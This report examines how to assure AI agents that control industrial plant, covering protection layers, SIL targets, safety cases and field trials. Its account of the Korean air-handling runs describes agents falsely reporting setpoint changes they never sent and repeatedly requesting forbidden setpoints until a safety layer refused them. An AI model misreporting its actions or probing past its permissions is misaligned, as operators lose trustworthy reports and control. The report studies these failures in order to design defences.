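# Assurance for AI Agents That Control Industrial Plant

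## What does it mean for an AI agent to control industrial plant?

An AI agent that controls industrial plant is software built on a learned model that observes a physical process, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. The plant is the process together with its equipment, such as a chemical reactor, a distillation column or a factory's air-handling system. Engineers have automated such plant for decades with controllers whose logic they wrote themselves and can read line by line. Training instead fixes a learned model's behaviour in a large set of numerical values, which engineers cannot read in the same way. A wrong action can injure people, release chemicals or destroy machinery, so anyone who installs an agent needs assurance, which is justified confidence that a stated claim about the system is true. One such claim is that the agent will never drive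 a vessel above its pressure limit. The amount of confidence needed, and the evidence for it, depend first on where the agent sits among the plant's other controls.

### The control stack

The lowest level consists of sensors, which measure properties such as temperature or flow, and actuators, such as valves, breakers and motors, which act on the process. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, or target value, and sends the actuator a command that should reduce the difference. Together they form a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook on computers that run physical processes from the US standards institute NIST, describes a typical installation as containing many such loops. Some are nested, so that one loop supplies the setpoint of another, and cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

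The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats one short cycle. In each cycle, according to *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the PLC reads the sensors, evaluates its logic using stored values and operator settings, and sends new commands to the actuators. The process's response is the input to the next cycle. Together, the controllers that hold the process at its operating point form the basic process control system.

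Supervisory control is the level above the individual control loops. In a refinery or power station, a supervisory controller sends setpoints to the field controllers and collects data from them. Pipelines and water networks use a similar arrangement over long distances, with a control centre that polls remote sites. Operators at this level use screens to watch the process and change setpoints.

The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only job is to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a predetermined threshold. It is one of several protection layers, each meant to stop an accident if the others fail. Another is a relief valve that opens under pressure alone. Plants traditionally kept the safety system physically separate from the control system, so that a control failure could not affect it. NIST notes that some newer designs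 let the two communicate, and some vendors combine them in a single device. In such plants, somebody has to check what an agent with access to the control system can reach in the safety system.

Suppose an agent concludes that a reactor would run more efficiently at 78 °C than at its present 80 °C. Its command should not go straight to the PLC. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on a working air-handling plant in Korea, but they route every command through a fixed layer of software. That layer checks whether the agent may change this setpoint, whether the new value is within the permitted range and whether a person has recently written a value to the plant. It then limits the size of the step, the total change over time and how soon one change can follow another. If the command passes, the layer writes the value, reads it back and records the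 result.

Nothing physical has happened yet. On its next scan, the reactor's PLC reads a temperature two degrees above the new target and computes a wider opening for the cooling valve. The valve moves, coolant flow rises, and the vessel cools over the following minutes while the PLC gradually reduces the valve opening. An accepted write is weak evidence that any of this will occur because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the control logic may overwrite the value or the loop may not use it. A read-back confirms that the PLC stored the value, but only process measurements confirm that it had an effect.

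### Three kinds of agent, and what is opaque about each

An optimiser works at the supervisory level. It searches for the operating point that meets the product specification at the lowest cost or energy use and adjusts the setpoints to match, while conventional control loops move the valves. The chemical company Evonik has described how it built the core of its optimiser COMPAS, in use in 2026 at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Engineers validated a physics-based simulation against operating data, ran more than a million scenarios through it, and trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. COMPAS displays recommendations on a dashboard and a human operator decides whether to follow them, so it is not yet an agent, though it would become one if its owners let it write the setpoints.

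The learned approximation is the opaque part of such an optimiser. An engineer can read the simulation's equations and the optimiser's objective, but cannot follow how the trained model gets from a feed composition to a column temperature, or tell from that temperature alone whether the model is extrapolating beyond its training data.

A learned controller replaces the control law itself. Its developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical score. The result is a policy, a function from sensor readings to commands. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several agents of this type directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated them, and then connected them to its existing control system to keep the plant's safety functions. Yokogawa does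 not specify whether the agents write valve positions or the setpoints of loops beneath them, which is the difference between a learned controller and a fast optimiser. The most common type of conventional controller has three adjustable gains, whose effect an engineer can work out on paper. A learned policy may have thousands of values with no individual physical meaning, and it outputs commands without explanations. Engineers can therefore read the score used in training, but they cannot read how the policy learned to earn it.

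A language-model agent reads procedures, alarm lists and plant descriptions, calls software tools to fetch measurements, and issues commands through other tools. It is attractive mainly for handling faults that nobody listed in advance. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) uses the model as a planner above conventional control loops, which it leaves unchanged. Software assembles a prompt *p* from the plant's state, the detected fault, relevant plant knowledge and the reasons for any earlier rejection. The model then draws a proposed action *a* from a probability distribution π(*a* | *p*). A separate validator accepts or rejects the action using either fixed rules or a simulation. After a set number of failed attempts, control passes to an engineered fallback.

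Because the model samples its action, the same prompt can produce a different proposal next time. Vyas and colleagues consider language models unsuitable as direct controllers because the models may invent component names, propose infeasible actions or ignore an actuator's limits. Language models are also too slow for a loop that must react in milliseconds, though they are fast enough for slow supervisory tasks that can allow tens of seconds for a decision.

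Unlike the other two, a language-model agent will explain itself at length, but the explanation is more output from the same model and may not give the real cause of the action. In one diagnosis that Joo and Kim recorded, the agent made twelve tool calls. Seven went to a structured store of plant knowledge, including two for entries that did not exist, and five went to plant data. An engineer can check every one of those calls, but they don't show how the model got from the answers to its diagnosis.

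Opaque reasoning is decision-making whose actual causes nobody can reliably identify, either from the model's internals or from its own explanations. A policy can be opaque even if it always returns the same command for the same readings, and even if engineers log all its inputs and outputs. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, describes language models, predictive systems and deep learning as often opaque. It leaves open whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial control.

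### Running the process or guarding it

An agent can run the process while conventional safeguards protect the plant, or it can be part of a safeguard, for instance by deciding when to shut down a reactor. These two roles require very different amounts of evidence.

When an agent that runs the process makes a bad move, the pressure climbs and the safety instrumented system trips. The error has created a demand, which is an occasion when a protection layer has to act. The owner loses production and the engineers have a fault to investigate. The owner must be able to claim that the agent does not create demands too often for the safeguards to handle, or of a type they cannot handle, and that it cannot disable them. This is a fairly modest claim, and ordinary operation supplies some of the evidence for it, because the logs show trips and near-trips.

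An agent inside the safeguard has to act nearly every time the plant needs it, and it takes a great deal of evidence to establish that its probability of failure on demand is that small. The evidence arrives slowly, because a safeguard may go years without a demand, and a fault in it can go unnoticed for as long. When the demand comes, the plant is in an abnormal state, for which a learned model is likely to have the least data. Evonik observes that historical records cover only a fraction of possible plant states and that some states have never occurred. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), who work for a company that builds industrial control systems, warn in *Agentic AI in OT* that models that perform well in normal ranges can break down at physical extremes.

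Another danger is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. If the same model runs the process and guards it, the misjudgement that starts an accident can also stop the safeguard from responding. CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings.

In practice an agent can drift from one position to the other. Many plants count an operator's response to an alarm as a protection layer, so an agent that takes over the response also takes on that protective role. Honeywell (2026) markets its control platform, Experion Cognition, as having agents that detect and mitigate abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. The planner that Vyas and colleagues describe is likewise designed to bring a faulty plant to a safe operating mode without a shutdown. If the plant's risk analysis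 takes credit for that response, the agent needs the same evidence as a safeguard, even if its vendor sells it as an assistant.

### Why plant differs from software

Much of what developers know about trusting AI agents comes from software, where they can usually undo a bad change by restoring the previous version. An agent that controls industrial plant can cause damage that nobody can undo, such as a ruptured vessel or a gas release.

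Plant also responds late. In Joo and Kim's system, a change to the chilled-water setpoint affects the water temperature, then the supply-air temperature, and then the test chamber. An agent that checks too early sees no effect and changes the setpoint again, and the chamber overshoots when both changes reach it. The enforced wait between commands reduces this risk. A setpoint can also be a valid number that the plant cannot reach, for example when cooling is already at its maximum.

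People usually deal with a misbehaving program by stopping it, but NIST warns that on a continuous process, rebooting a component is usually unacceptable and owners must plan outages days or weeks ahead. A stop can be dangerous as well as costly, because a reaction that gives off heat continues to do so after the coolant pump stops. One stop can also trigger others, and Joo and Kim's incident records include a cascade of stops at low airflow. Before anyone gives an agent or its monitor a stop button, engineers have to work out which state the plant can safely rest in and how to get it there.

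The hardest difference for a designer to handle may be that the same command can be safe at one moment and dangerous the next. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of "set machine speed to 100 RPM", which is acceptable only when nothing is interrupting the light curtain, a protective beam sensor. Similarly, opening a tank's inlet valve is fine when the tank is 50 per cent full but wrong when it is 96 per cent full.

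Suppose the same command requires opposite answers from a filter in two different plant states. A filter that reads only the command's text receives identical input both times, so if it answers correctly in the first state with probability *q*, it answers correctly in the second with probability 1 − *q*. Its expected number of correct answers is *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 out of 2 for any value of *q*, so improving the model cannot raise it.

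Taukoor and colleagues also tried four openly available language models on 15 such pairs. Given only the text, one model allowed every command and another refused every command, so neither got any pairs right. Given the machine's state as well, the four models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. The models were small, the researchers wrote most of the rules themselves, and no command reached a machine, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current frontier model would do. The proof does not depend on these scores. Evidence that an agent issues sensible commands is of little use unless it includes the plant state in which the agent issued each one.

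### Industrial use in 2026

Krans and Idzikowski judged that most industrial deployments in mid-2026 still monitored equipment and notified people. They saw recommendation as the next step and full autonomy as a longer-term aim. The Fadhili agents are more advanced, as is Honeywell's live proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, which automated control-room decisions. Honeywell planned a commercial release for the third quarter of 2026. On 1 December, *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* (Cassels, 2026) reported that Emerson, another large automation supplier, was adding agent features to its chemical-process software.

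Language models have moved quickly towards the equipment. In December 2025, CISA and its partners still described them as typically running in business networks, with predictive models closer to the machinery. By October 2026, Joo and Kim had published live runs in which language-model agents changed setpoints. Most commercial accounts come from companies that sell or operate the systems, so they are better evidence of use than of safety. They probably understate use, since Krans and Idzikowski report that engineers and operators are trying AI tools on their own initiative, often without clear rules from their employers.

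### Four sources of evidence

If people cannot reliably determine why an agent acts as it does, their confidence in it has to be based on what they can observe, prove or enforce from outside the agent.

In testing, engineers put the agent through chosen situations, first in simulation and later on real equipment, and measure how it behaves.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies a precisely written requirement, such as a maximum pressure, in every case the model covers.

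A runtime monitor is a component, separate from the agent, that checks the agent's actions or the plant's state during operation. It can block an action, replace it or hand the plant to a simple fallback controller. The question here is what the plant's defences currently prevent.

The plant's owner keeps a forensic record out of the agent's reach. Investigators can use it to reconstruct what happened in an episode and why. Sometimes they can also replay the episode with one event removed to test whether that event caused the outcome.

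## How safe must the plant be, and what must the argument show?

How much evidence an agent needs depends on how rare an accident must be and how much other equipment does to prevent it. Process engineers quantified both long before anyone connected a learned model to a reactor. Their method also applies to agents, but some of its standard figures may not.

### Setting a tolerable frequency

Companies usually start from the risk of death. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) sets out the UK limits. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable if it is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

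Between those limits, the owner must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator wrote for major-hazard sites and has since withdrawn, an owner must adopt any reasonable measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The duty therefore continues even after the plant meets a numerical target. If a cheap hard-wired limit on an agent's commands would make the plant safer, the owner needs a good reason not to fit it.

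The limits on a person's risk cover every hazard that person faces, so an engineer studying one type of accident needs a stricter target for it. For a new site, Stanley and colleagues start from a broadly acceptable frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year for accidents that kill one person. They divide this by ten, because a site may have about ten possible accidents of that size, which gives a target of 1 in 100,000 a year for each. Among 1,000 identical reactors, that would mean about one such accident a century. The target for an accident that kills ten people is 1 in a million a year.

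These targets are partly a matter of company policy. Stanley and colleagues would allow an existing site ten times the frequency they would allow a new one. They have also seen similar sites use targets that differ by orders of magnitude, with little justification. Anyone who argues that an agent is safe enough has to state and defend the target.

### Dividing the work among protection layers

Layer of protection analysis is a way to work out whether a plant's safeguards are enough to meet the target. Several chemical companies developed versions of it in the 1990s, as Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, recount. Bridges and Dowell were the principal authors of the 2001 textbook on the method. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, estimates how many times a year the cause occurs, and multiplies by each layer's probability of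 failure on demand (PFD):

accident frequency = frequency of the cause × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

After the Buncefield fuel depot explosion of 2005, the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group published a fuller version in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. This version includes the chance that other necessary conditions hold, such as somebody being nearby, and adds up the results for every cause of the same accident.

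The group's guidance sets three conditions for a protection layer. The layer must be able to prevent the consequence by itself, it must be independent of the cause and of the other layers, and somebody must be able to check that it still works. A high-level alarm alone fails the first condition, because a person still has to decide what to do and do it in time. The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent. If they share parts, Bridges and colleagues require a more detailed method that models those parts explicitly, such as a fault tree.

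If the calculated frequency is above the target, the gap between them sets the requirement for a safety function, which is one task of the safety instrumented system, such as stopping the feed at high pressure. The first edition of IEC 61511, the process industries' standard for safety instrumented systems, defined four bands of reliability for these functions (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2003).

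| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function acts continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

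Functions that need SIL 4 are rare in the process industries. IEC advises designers to avoid needing one by changing the process or adding other layers of protection, because such reliability is hard to achieve and maintain.

### A reactor under an agent's control

Suppose an agent sets the temperature and feed rate of a chemical reactor. About once in ten years (0.1 a year), it makes a mistake that would burst the vessel and kill someone if nothing intervened. The relief valve fails 1 time in 100, and the operator's response to a high-pressure alarm fails 1 time in 10. The target for a fatal burst is 1 in 100,000 a year.

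With only the valve and the alarm, the accident frequency is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year,

or 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the target. The safety function must make up that factor of ten, so it may fail at most 1 time in 10. This is an easy requirement, just outside the least demanding end of SIL 1.

If the agent also decides which alarms to show the operator, the misjudgement that caused the excursion may lead it to suppress the alarm too. The analyst can then no longer count the operator's response as an independent layer. Without that layer, the frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, and the safety function may fail at most 1 time in 100, which is the most demanding end of SIL 1.

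If the agent also causes ten times as many excursions, making one a year, the frequency before the safety function acts is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year. The function may then fail at most 1 time in 1,000, the most demanding end of SIL 2. This requirement is a hundred times stricter than at the start, although the reactor, the valve and the target are unchanged.

Any further increase in the demand rate would change the type of requirement. HSE's *Control systems* sets the threshold at one demand a year. Above that rate, engineers specify a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour, because a function that has to act often will probably be needed soon after it fails.

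The example also assigns the whole allowance to the agent's mistakes. If a failed cooling pump can burst the same vessel, the analyst adds the two frequencies and compares the sum with the target, so the safety function has to be even more reliable.

The figures for the other layers need checking too. A failure probability of 1 in 100 is reasonable for a relief valve alone, but many relief valves have block valves beside them that maintenance crews close and may forget to reopen. Bridges and colleagues report that companies found these block valves wrongly closed 1 to 4 per cent of the time, even when they were tagged as sealed open. The industry guidelines therefore assign the whole assembly a failure probability of 1 in 10 until the site has better safeguards or an independent audit shows an error rate below 0.5 per cent. In the last version of the reactor example, that change alone would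 tighten the requirement on the safety function to 1 in 10,000, which is SIL 3.

An agent can make these figures too optimistic without any sign of it in the maintenance records. Engineers size a relief valve for particular events, such as a loss of cooling. If the agent raises the feed rate and the temperature together, the pressure may rise faster than the valve can relieve it, and the valve will then not protect the vessel even if it opens correctly. The operator's failure rate of 1 in 10 also assumes enough time to respond. HSE gives that figure as typical of a well-designed system and allows 1 in 100 at best, where the owner has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

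### What an owner may claim for an ordinary control system

An agent that runs the process usually works through the basic process control system, which few owners build to the standard for safety equipment. IEC 61511 limits how reliable an analyst may assume such a system to be, both when its failure could cause an accident and when it is counted as protection against one.

When analysts count the control system as a cause of a hazardous event, its dangerous failure rate "shall not be assumed to be better than" 10⁻⁵ per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 0.09 failures a year, which analysts round to 0.1. The reactor example uses 0.1, the lowest rate an analyst may assume.

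Ed Marszal, a member of the US committee for the standard, explains the reasoning in a podcast by his consultancy, Kenexis. SIL 1 for continuous operation begins at 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, so anyone who claims a lower rate is claiming a safety-critical controller and must design, test and maintain it as one. Marszal concedes that the limit is pessimistic for ordinary control loops, since at that rate a small plant with 100 of them would have ten dangerous failures a year. He defends it partly because people switch loops to manual or alter them without a formal review.

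That pessimism reflects long experience with conventional loops. Learned agents have no comparable record, so an owner has to produce evidence that an agent fails no more than 0.1 times a year. One bad decision by an agent can also move several setpoints at once, with an effect like that of several control loops failing together. A hazard study that considers failures one at a time may miss that combination.

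When an ordinary control system serves as a protection, the 2016 edition of the standard lets the owner claim that it reduces risk by a factor of at most 10. The first edition required the factor to be below 10. If an agent within such a system watches for rising pressure and cuts the feed, the owner can therefore claim no more than a tenfold reduction for it, however well it does in tests. To claim more, the owner would have to build the function to the safety standard. Whether a learned model can meet that standard is for regulators and standards bodies to decide.

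The 2016 edition also limits how often one control system may appear in the same accident sequence. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal illustrates the rule with a furnace that heats liquid flowing through a tube. If the flow stops, the tube can overheat and burst. The control system regulates the flow, raises an alarm when the tube gets hot, and can turn the burner down to a minimum flame. If a fault in the flow control starts the sequence, the analyst may count either the alarm or turning down the burner as a layer of protection, but not both. If a separate pump fails instead, the analyst may count both, provided they have separate sensors, wiring cards and outputs and share only the processor. Marszal's fault trees show that two such layers can reduce the risk by a factor of 100, but not 1,000, because a processor failure disables both.

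If one agent both runs the furnace and decides when to turn down the burner, the two jobs share much more than a processor, so the analyst should give the agent no credit for correcting its own mistake. Adding a second copy of the model is a poor remedy, because both copies have the same training and are likely to misread the same situation. Similarly, the 2016 edition does not count a standby controller as independent of the main one, because the two share components and undetected faults.

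An agent can also compromise a protection layer through its bypasses. Bridges and colleagues insist that a layer's failure probability covers everything that could stop it working, including isolation valves and software bypasses. If an agent can bypass a trip or change its pressure limit, the agent is part of the safety function, and its unreliability adds to that function's failure probability. Removing the agent's write access to those settings will often be easier than proving that it will never misuse that access.

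### Claims, arguments and evidence

Layer of protection analysis identifies which numbers have to be true, but it does not show that they are. Bridges and colleagues complain that analysts often take failure probabilities from published lists without checking that their own equipment achieves them. The owner has to justify each number in the safety case.

A safety case has three main components: claims, evidence and arguments. A claim states that something has a property, for example that a reactor is safe enough. Evidence establishes a fact that bears on a claim, and an argument explains why the evidence and any smaller claims are enough to support a larger one. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby added stricter rules in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The reasoning should be deductive wherever possible, so that the main claim must be true if the smaller claims are. The case must also record its defeaters,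 which are specific reasons a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes one more component, the side claim, which states an assumption that an argument needs.

For the reactor, the top claim could be that, while the agent runs the process within its operating envelope, its mistakes burst the vessel and kill someone at most once in 100,000 years. Four smaller claims would support it.

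| Claim | Possible evidence | A defeater to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent causes at most 0.1 dangerous excursions a year | Simulations, plant trials, operating logs | The trials left out start-up, when the reactor is hardest to control |
| The relief valve, the alarm response and the safety function fail no more often than the analysis assumes | Test and maintenance records, operator drills | The agent can raise the pressure faster than the valve can relieve it |
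| The agent cannot weaken these layers, and no single fault affects both it and them | Access permissions, wiring drawings, common-cause analysis | The agent can change the alarm's pressure limit |
| The plant and the agent are still as they were when engineers collected the evidence | Change records, runtime monitoring | The supplier has updated the model |

The first two claims support the top claim through the multiplication 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001. This multiplication is valid only if the side claim in the third row, independence, holds. The fourth claim limits the case to the conditions that the evidence covers. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a way to keep such a claim current and illustrate it with a nuclear inspection robot. When a runtime monitor detects that an assumption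 has failed, software marks the affected claim as reopened. So far they have implemented only the design stage of their scheme.

In the reactor's safety case, the agent has to meet a much weaker requirement than the layers around it. Together, the other layers must reduce the accident frequency by a factor of 10,000, while the agent only has to avoid dangerous mistakes for about ten years at a stretch. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend this arrangement for AI in general. They argue that very high confidence in a component requires a near-complete understanding of how it works, which nobody can get for a learned model, so designers should trust the model as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems that they understand. They contrast this with making the model itself trustworthy through training and testing, and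 accept that many systems will need some of both.

### Dealing with a defeater

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the rules of Assurance 2.0 to a claim that monitoring will detect every new type of cyberattack within a day. The doubt, or defeater, is whether detection would be that quick. The developers can show that the doubt is unfounded, change the system so that it no longer matters, or record it as a residual risk that somebody must accept before the system goes into use.

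In the reactor case, one defeater is that the agent can change the alarm's pressure limit. Engineers might defeat it by showing that the control system rejects any such command. If the command gets through, they could mitigate the problem with a separate hard-wired alarm. If the owner does neither and accepts the residual doubt, the analyst has to stop counting the alarm, and the safety function must then meet a stricter requirement of failing no more than 1 time in 100.

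Few defeaters are this easy to quantify. If the trials left out start-up, for example, nobody can say by what factor the agent's estimated excursion rate is wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also points out that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for how much evidence is enough, presumably because it depends on the use. Somebody has to decide how much is enough, and critics of safety cases doubt that the people who usually decide are well placed to do so.

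### Do safety cases encourage people to fool themselves?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to explain away the rest, so an engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to think so. Leveson argued that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, as hazard analysis traditionally does. She also complained that advocates of safety cases had published opinions and instructions but hardly any data on whether the cases prevent accidents.

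Her main example was the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, and the Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that competent work on that case would have exposed the danger. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

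An agent that causes one dangerous excursion a year on average, ten times the rate in the claim, would still have none in more than a third of its years. The owner of an agent that has run a reactor for a year without an excursion could easily make the same assumption and be wrong.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the equipment write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the writers would start from what could go wrong. Assurance 2.0 goes further by making the search for objections part of the method. Reviewers write counterclaims, which state the opposite of a claim, and build countercases to support them. The finished case must include the objections, called defeaters, and the responses to them, so a regulator can see what the developers considered and may notice a missing objection.

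Defenders of safety cases can also point out that other methods are open to the same bias. Bridges and colleagues have watched analysts "cook" a layer of protection analysis that missed its target, adding favourable assumptions about ignition or about who would be nearby. A written argument at least lets outsiders see such assumptions and challenge them.

These replies answer Leveson's point about bias better than her point about data. The quality of a list of defeaters depends on who writes it, and a team that wants its agent approved can fill the list with doubts it already knows how to answer. Leveson's own hazard analysis method is a partial remedy, because it covers accidents caused by interactions between components as well as by broken parts. Bloomfield and Rushby cite it with approval and call for new hazard analysis methods suited to AI. For the reactor, people who do not answer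 to the project's managers should carry out that analysis before the trials begin, so that there is time to test the start-up conditions that worry them.

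## What has happened when AI agents were given real plant to run?

An owner who claims that an agent causes at most one dangerous excursion in ten years could support the claim with accounts of similar agents running similar plant, but few have been published. A learned controller has run a distillation column in Japan since 2022, several more run part of a Saudi gas plant, and by 2018 Google was letting an AI system control the cooling in some of its data centres. Language-model agents arrived later, and the most detailed account of what they do with real equipment comes from a plant that dries air.

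### Testing agents on a plant's own history

Joo and Kim used an air-handling plant that belongs to the Korea Institute of Energy Research. It supplies a test chamber with the very dry air that some factories need, and several research groups use it every day. Joo and Kim first tested whether language models could interpret the plant's records. They registered three hypotheses and 1,304 trials in advance, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

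The agent had to interpret readings in five of the nine tasks and diagnose a real incident in the other four. Each task had a main trap, a misjudgment that the data made plausible. In one incident, the drying unit's automatic control had stopped the unit twice outside its schedule, and the trap was to blame a fault.

Joo and Kim gave the tasks to four openly available models, the largest about 80 times the size of the smallest. When the prompt gave only the names, units and quality flags on the plant's display, the models avoided the main trap in 60.5% of trials. This rose to 80.2% when the prompt also included structured knowledge about the plant's sensors, automatic logic and past incidents. The smallest model's overall task score improved about as much as the largest's.

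The size of the improvement is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 38 percentage points. Most of it came from three tasks whose answers were in the added text, where trap avoidance rose by 45 to 70 points. In two diagnosis tasks whose lessons were not in the text, the changes were +13 and −3 points. In the other four tasks, the models had already avoided the trap every time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents use facts they are given, but weak evidence that they can work out an unfamiliar fault.

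When the agents had a search tool for the operating journal, they used it in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. In a separate experiment, Joo and Kim removed the lesson of one incident from the prompt but left the journal entry available, and the average score on that incident fell from 0.885 to 0.642. An agent may therefore overlook a near miss that the owner has recorded only in a journal.

### Fourteen live runs

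Joo and Kim then let agents change one permitted setpoint per run on the working plant. Every command went through the plant's fixed safety layer, which checked permission, range and recent human changes, in that order, and then applied limits on step size, cumulative change and timing.

| | Dew-point task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Bring the dew point of the air leaving the chamber up to between −24 and −21 °C | Warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, within a band of 0.3 to 0.9 °C above its starting temperature |
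| Permitted setpoint | Air handler's humidity, 3 to 7 per cent | Supply-air temperature, 15 to 21 °C |
| Runs that reached the band | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Time to reach it after the first command | 15 to 21 minutes | 57 to 65 minutes |

The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. Both failed runs began with the chamber unusually warm after daytime experiments. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes, so neither shows whether the plant could have reached the band.

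The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for setpoints not permitted in that run, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the step limit. Joo and Kim had told the agents only the goal, so the agents had to learn from the refusals which setpoint they could change and by how much. One night an agent tried to change the drying rotor's setpoint, was refused, and ten seconds later raised the permitted humidity setpoint instead. Eleven of the fifteen forbidden requests were for the chilled-water setpoint. The plant's knowledge base includes advice to adjust that setpoint together with the supply-air temperature.

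The cumulative limit also conflicted with the temperature goal. The chamber warms by 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree added to the supply-air setpoint, so the 3 °C limit allowed a rise of about 0.5 °C. That was enough to enter the band but short of the 0.6 °C the agent had to aim for. In one run, the agent kept requesting increases until five consecutive refusals ended the run.

The refusals are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would break a rule it knew. They are better evidence that an agent will try any setpoint its knowledge connects with its goal, so something outside the agent needs to enforce its permissions. Joo and Kim do not report what the refused commands would have done to the plant, or how well an operator or a conventional controller would have done the same tasks. They also tested diagnosis only on past incidents, so the live runs provide no evidence of how an agent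 would handle a fault as it developed.

### Changes that the agents only reported

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. In the longest case, an agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with values it said it had read back. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed the difference to the plant. An operator who trusted those messages could have searched for a fault in a working controller.

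Joo and Kim checked each factual claim the agent made against the evidence available to it in that turn. With GLM-5.2, the model used in most of the runs, between 24 and 68 per cent of the claims in a run were unsupported. With gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data in every turn, the range was 4 to 19 per cent. In two of the GLM-5.2 runs, software supplied current readings with each prompt and asked again when the agent answered without using a tool. In those runs, 31 to 38 per cent of claims were unsupported, compared with 47 to 59 per cent in similar but longer runs without this help.

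The safety layer's log exposed the false reports, and Joo and Kim conclude that such a log, rather than the agent's own account, should be the record of what happened. But the layer could do nothing about the missing changes, because it checks only the commands that reach it. A chamber that stays slightly too cool does little harm. If an agent on a reactor reported increasing the coolant flow without sending a command, the same safety layer would have nothing to refuse, and only a check on the reactor's temperature or flow would reveal the problem.

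### Two valves on a distillation column

The longest-running case at a chemical plant is a column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, so the column needs a steady liquid level and careful heating. Conventional controllers could not keep the level steady while making full use of waste heat. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the plant, in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa. The agent took over those valves and set their positions directly.

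Yokogawa and the plant's owner at the time, JSR, introduced the agent in stages. They trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then checked its output against past operating data, including periods when the plant had problems, and against live data. They also asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed the agent's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted.

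The agent controlled the valves by itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Fixed rules limited its commands, the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and safety systems stayed active, and operators could switch it off. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". He reports that nobody took over manually during the trial and that all the product met its specification.

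In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators never took over, but this was partly because of the advice they got over the phone. The lack of a takeover is also weak evidence about rare accidents. An owner may want to claim no more than one dangerous excursion in ten years, and 35 days is about a hundredth of that time.

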